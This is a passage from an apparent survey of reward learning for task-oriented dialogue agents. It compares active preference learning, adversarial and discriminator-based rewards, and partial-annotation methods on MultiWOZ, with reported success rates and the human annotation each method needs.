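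Other recent results are more favourable. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a rule with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels it needs, and reports consistent improvements over earlier rules on real preference data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, suggests that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a language model already tuned for reward modelling. That change doesn't require choosing comparisons, so a fair test of active selection should include it in the baseline.

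### Learning from people who do the job well

Active learning still needs someone to judge dialogues. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recordings of people doing the agent's job, such as human operators who book hotels, and looks for a reward function under which their behaviour would be optimal. But many reward functions fit, including one that gives zero for everything, since it makes any behaviour optimal.

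Adversarial learning narrows the choice by comparing the operators with the agent. A classifier called the discriminator reads a dialogue and outputs D, the probability that a human operator conducted it. Its loss is the cross-entropy of the success classifiers, with different labels:

loss = −log D(human dialogue) − log(1 − D(machine dialogue))

These labels require no human annotation, because developers know which dialogues came from the agent. The agent receives the discriminator's output, D, as its reward and learns to produce dialogues that look more human. The discriminator then learns from the agent's new dialogues, and the two steps repeat.

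Suppose human operators check the price range before offering a hotel in 30% of dialogues, and the agent does so in 10%. If the dialogues are otherwise alike and the training data has equal numbers of human and agent dialogues, the best possible discriminator gives a D of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to dialogues with this check and 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44 to those without it. The agent therefore earns more reward by checking more often. Once it also checks in 30% of dialogues, both values are 0.5 and checking no longer earns extra reward.

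This repeated training makes the discriminator harder to exploit than a fixed reward model. If the agent finds an odd kind of dialogue that scores well, the discriminator is soon trained on many examples of it labelled "machine", and the score falls. The disadvantage is that the agent is learning from a reward that keeps changing.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) used such a reward to make a chatbot's replies sound human. Sounding human is not enough for an agent with a task, such as finding the right restaurant, because a human operator can also fail at it.

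### Where the outcome labels come back in

Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, gave the discriminator only successful dialogues as positive examples. They first trained a restaurant search agent to imitate recorded dialogues, then trained it on 6,000 dialogues with a simulated user. The adversarial reward improved the success rate by 7.4% over imitation alone, compared with 4.2% for a hand-written reward that gave points for each detail handled correctly. A reward based on the simulator's record of success did better than both.

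This approach still needs outcome labels, though only for the positive examples, because a person or program has to pick out the successful dialogues. Liu and Lane started with 500 successful dialogues, which a program had checked against known goals. With only 100 or 250, the reward did not produce a clearly better agent.

Liu and Lane also noticed that an improving agent can find good ways to handle a call that differ from the original examples. The discriminator then gives these calls low rewards, which discourages them. Liu and Lane therefore added calls with positive user feedback to the set of good examples. In simulation, collecting this feedback on 10% or 20% of calls raised the success rate.

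### A reward for every action

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, avoided outcome labels during training. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of over 10,000 conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays an agent who finds hotels, restaurants, trains and so on. Their reward model scores each action in its state instead of the whole dialogue:

reward = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

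Training raises f for states and actions from the human dialogues and lowers it for those from the agent's dialogues. The second term is larger for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps the policy from settling on one way of talking too early.

With a rule-based simulated user, the agent succeeded in 86.5% of dialogues. The same learning algorithm reached 59.1% with a hand-written reward, and Liu and Lane's method reached 61.2%. When the agent received the sum of the new rewards only at the end of each dialogue, it succeeded in 76.4%. So the improvement comes partly from what the reward measures and partly from giving it at every turn.

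Successful dialogues also had a higher average return than failed ones (11 against −72), although nobody had labelled which dialogues succeeded. Crowdworkers read pairs of simulated dialogues and judged which agent had done the task better. They chose the new agent in 59 of 100 cases and the agent with the hand-written reward in 10, and the other 31 were draws.

With a neural network as the simulated user, however, the agent trained on the learned reward succeeded only 19.7% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the hand-written reward. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which often gave unreasonable replies. An agent trained on a learned reward still needs a realistic user to practise on.

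Li, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, got worse results with the alternating method on the same collection. Two versions levelled off at about 81% success, compared with about 87% for a hand-written reward. Imitating the human dialogues without any adversarial reward also did better. Li and colleagues point out that their agent had to choose one of 300 actions, while Takanobu's could combine many in one turn, which makes it easier to include the right one.

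Success rates differ even more between the baselines than between the new methods. A hand-written reward led to 59% success in the study by Takanobu and colleagues and 87% in the other, so a weak baseline may explain some of the large gain that Takanobu and colleagues report.

Li and colleagues proposed training the discriminator first and then freezing it. In the first stage, a second network generates states and actions, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from human ones. Because the reward no longer changes after this stage, developers can use it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. With the DQN algorithm, the success rate rose from 87.0% to 98.5%, and dialogues became shorter. A version of the reward trained without hotel dialogues still helped to train a hotel agent.

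However, this reward adds log D to the old hand-written reward, which gives 80 points for success and −40 for failure. An action with D = 0.74 loses 0.3 points, and one with D = 0.05 loses 3. The learned part therefore mostly guides the agent from turn to turn, and whether the dialogue counts as good still depends on the check against the user's goal. The method speeds up training in a simulator, but it requires the user's goal, which is hidden when the user is real.

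### Demonstrations need annotation too

The restaurant line's software records its own actions and what it has inferred about the caller. When two people talk, an annotator has to record this information instead. If the tourist says "I would like moderate price range please", the annotator records the new state (restaurant, price range = moderate). If the agent then suggests two places, the annotator records the action (inform, name) with both names. The methods of Takanobu and Li need these feature labels for every turn, and the labels have become the main expense.

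Huang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation*, tried to train an agent with fewer labels. They kept all annotations for a small share of the MultiWOZ dialogues and deleted the agent's actions from the rest. Their method has three steps.

1. **Guess the missing actions.** A model predicts each action from the agent's words and from the states before and after them. If a restaurant's phone number has just become known, the agent probably gave it.
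2. **Place similar actions close together.** Each action becomes a list of numbers, and actions that change the state in similar ways get similar lists. A wrong guess then does less harm if it is close to the right action.
3. **Learn how human dialogues progress.** A recurrent network predicts the human agent's next action from the dialogue so far. The reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that this network gives it.

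An action with a probability of 50% would get a reward of −0.7, and one with a probability of 1% would get −4.6. The network learns only from human dialogues, so there is no discriminator to retrain, which makes the reward more stable.

The table gives success rates with the rule-based simulated user.

| Fully annotated dialogues | Hand-written reward | Takanobu's method | Takanobu's method with guessed actions | Huang's method |
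|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.1% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| 10% | 36.7% | 53.2% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 41.2% | 59.1% | 68.7% | 86.7% |

With a fifth of the dialogues fully annotated, Huang's method did about as well as Takanobu's did with all of them annotated. Guessing the missing actions helped Takanobu's method only a little, so most of the improvement comes from the second and third steps.

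Partly annotating a dataset is still a lot of work, because the dialogues that weren't fully annotated kept their state annotations. Huang and colleagues also tested their method with 10% of dialogues fully annotated and only the text of the rest. The success rate fell from 81.8% to 72.4%, still well above the 50.2% for Takanobu's method with guessed actions. The simulated user also depended on annotations of what the tourists said, which the researchers did not reduce.

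### Are people the right model for an agent?

All rewards learned from demonstrations favour what people did, which may not be what the agent should do. Su and colleagues argue that there is no reason to suppose a human operator acts optimally, especially when speech recognition is poor. An operator who hears every word rarely needs to ask "did you say English?", but an agent that mishears many words should ask often. A discriminator trained on ordinary phone calls would penalise these questions because human operators rarely ask them. Wizard-of-Oz experiments can expose human operators to the same recognition errors, but they are expensive.

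The human agents in MultiWOZ also made mistakes. Only 75% of the human dialogues succeeded by the check that Takanobu and colleagues used, partly because the people playing tourists forgot to request some of the items on their task sheets. An agent can still outperform its examples, as theirs did, if the mistakes vary and the good habits are common, but it has no way to learn from those examples that a common habit annoys users.

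### What each method still asks of people

| Method | Judgements of outcomes | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
| Asking every caller | One per call | None |
| Active reward learning (Su) | About 150 in 850 calls | 8,565 earlier calls, unlabelled |
| Active preference selection (Asghari; Melikidze) | 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons for an assistant | Writing or collecting prompts |
| Adversarial reward for whole dialogues (Liu and Lane) | More than 250 successful examples, plus occasional feedback | Recorded dialogues with annotated actions and user goals |
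| Adversarial reward for each action (Takanobu) | None in training | States and actions for thousands of dialogues |
| Frozen discriminator (Li) | A success check for every simulated dialogue | The same annotations |
| Partial annotation (Huang) | None in training | All annotations for 5% to 20% of dialogues; states or only text for the rest |

The last four methods also require building a user simulator. In the active selection studies, AI models made the comparisons, so human annotators could need to make more of them.

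For a service that already has callers, active reward learning takes far less labeling work than the other methods. It needs yes-or-no answers from about 150 callers, whereas fully annotating even 10% of MultiWOZ, about 840 dialogues of roughly seven turns each, means recording the state and the action in nearly 6,000 turns. Demonstrations make more sense for a company whose human staff already do the job and log each step in its software, since most of the annotation exists before work on the agent begins.
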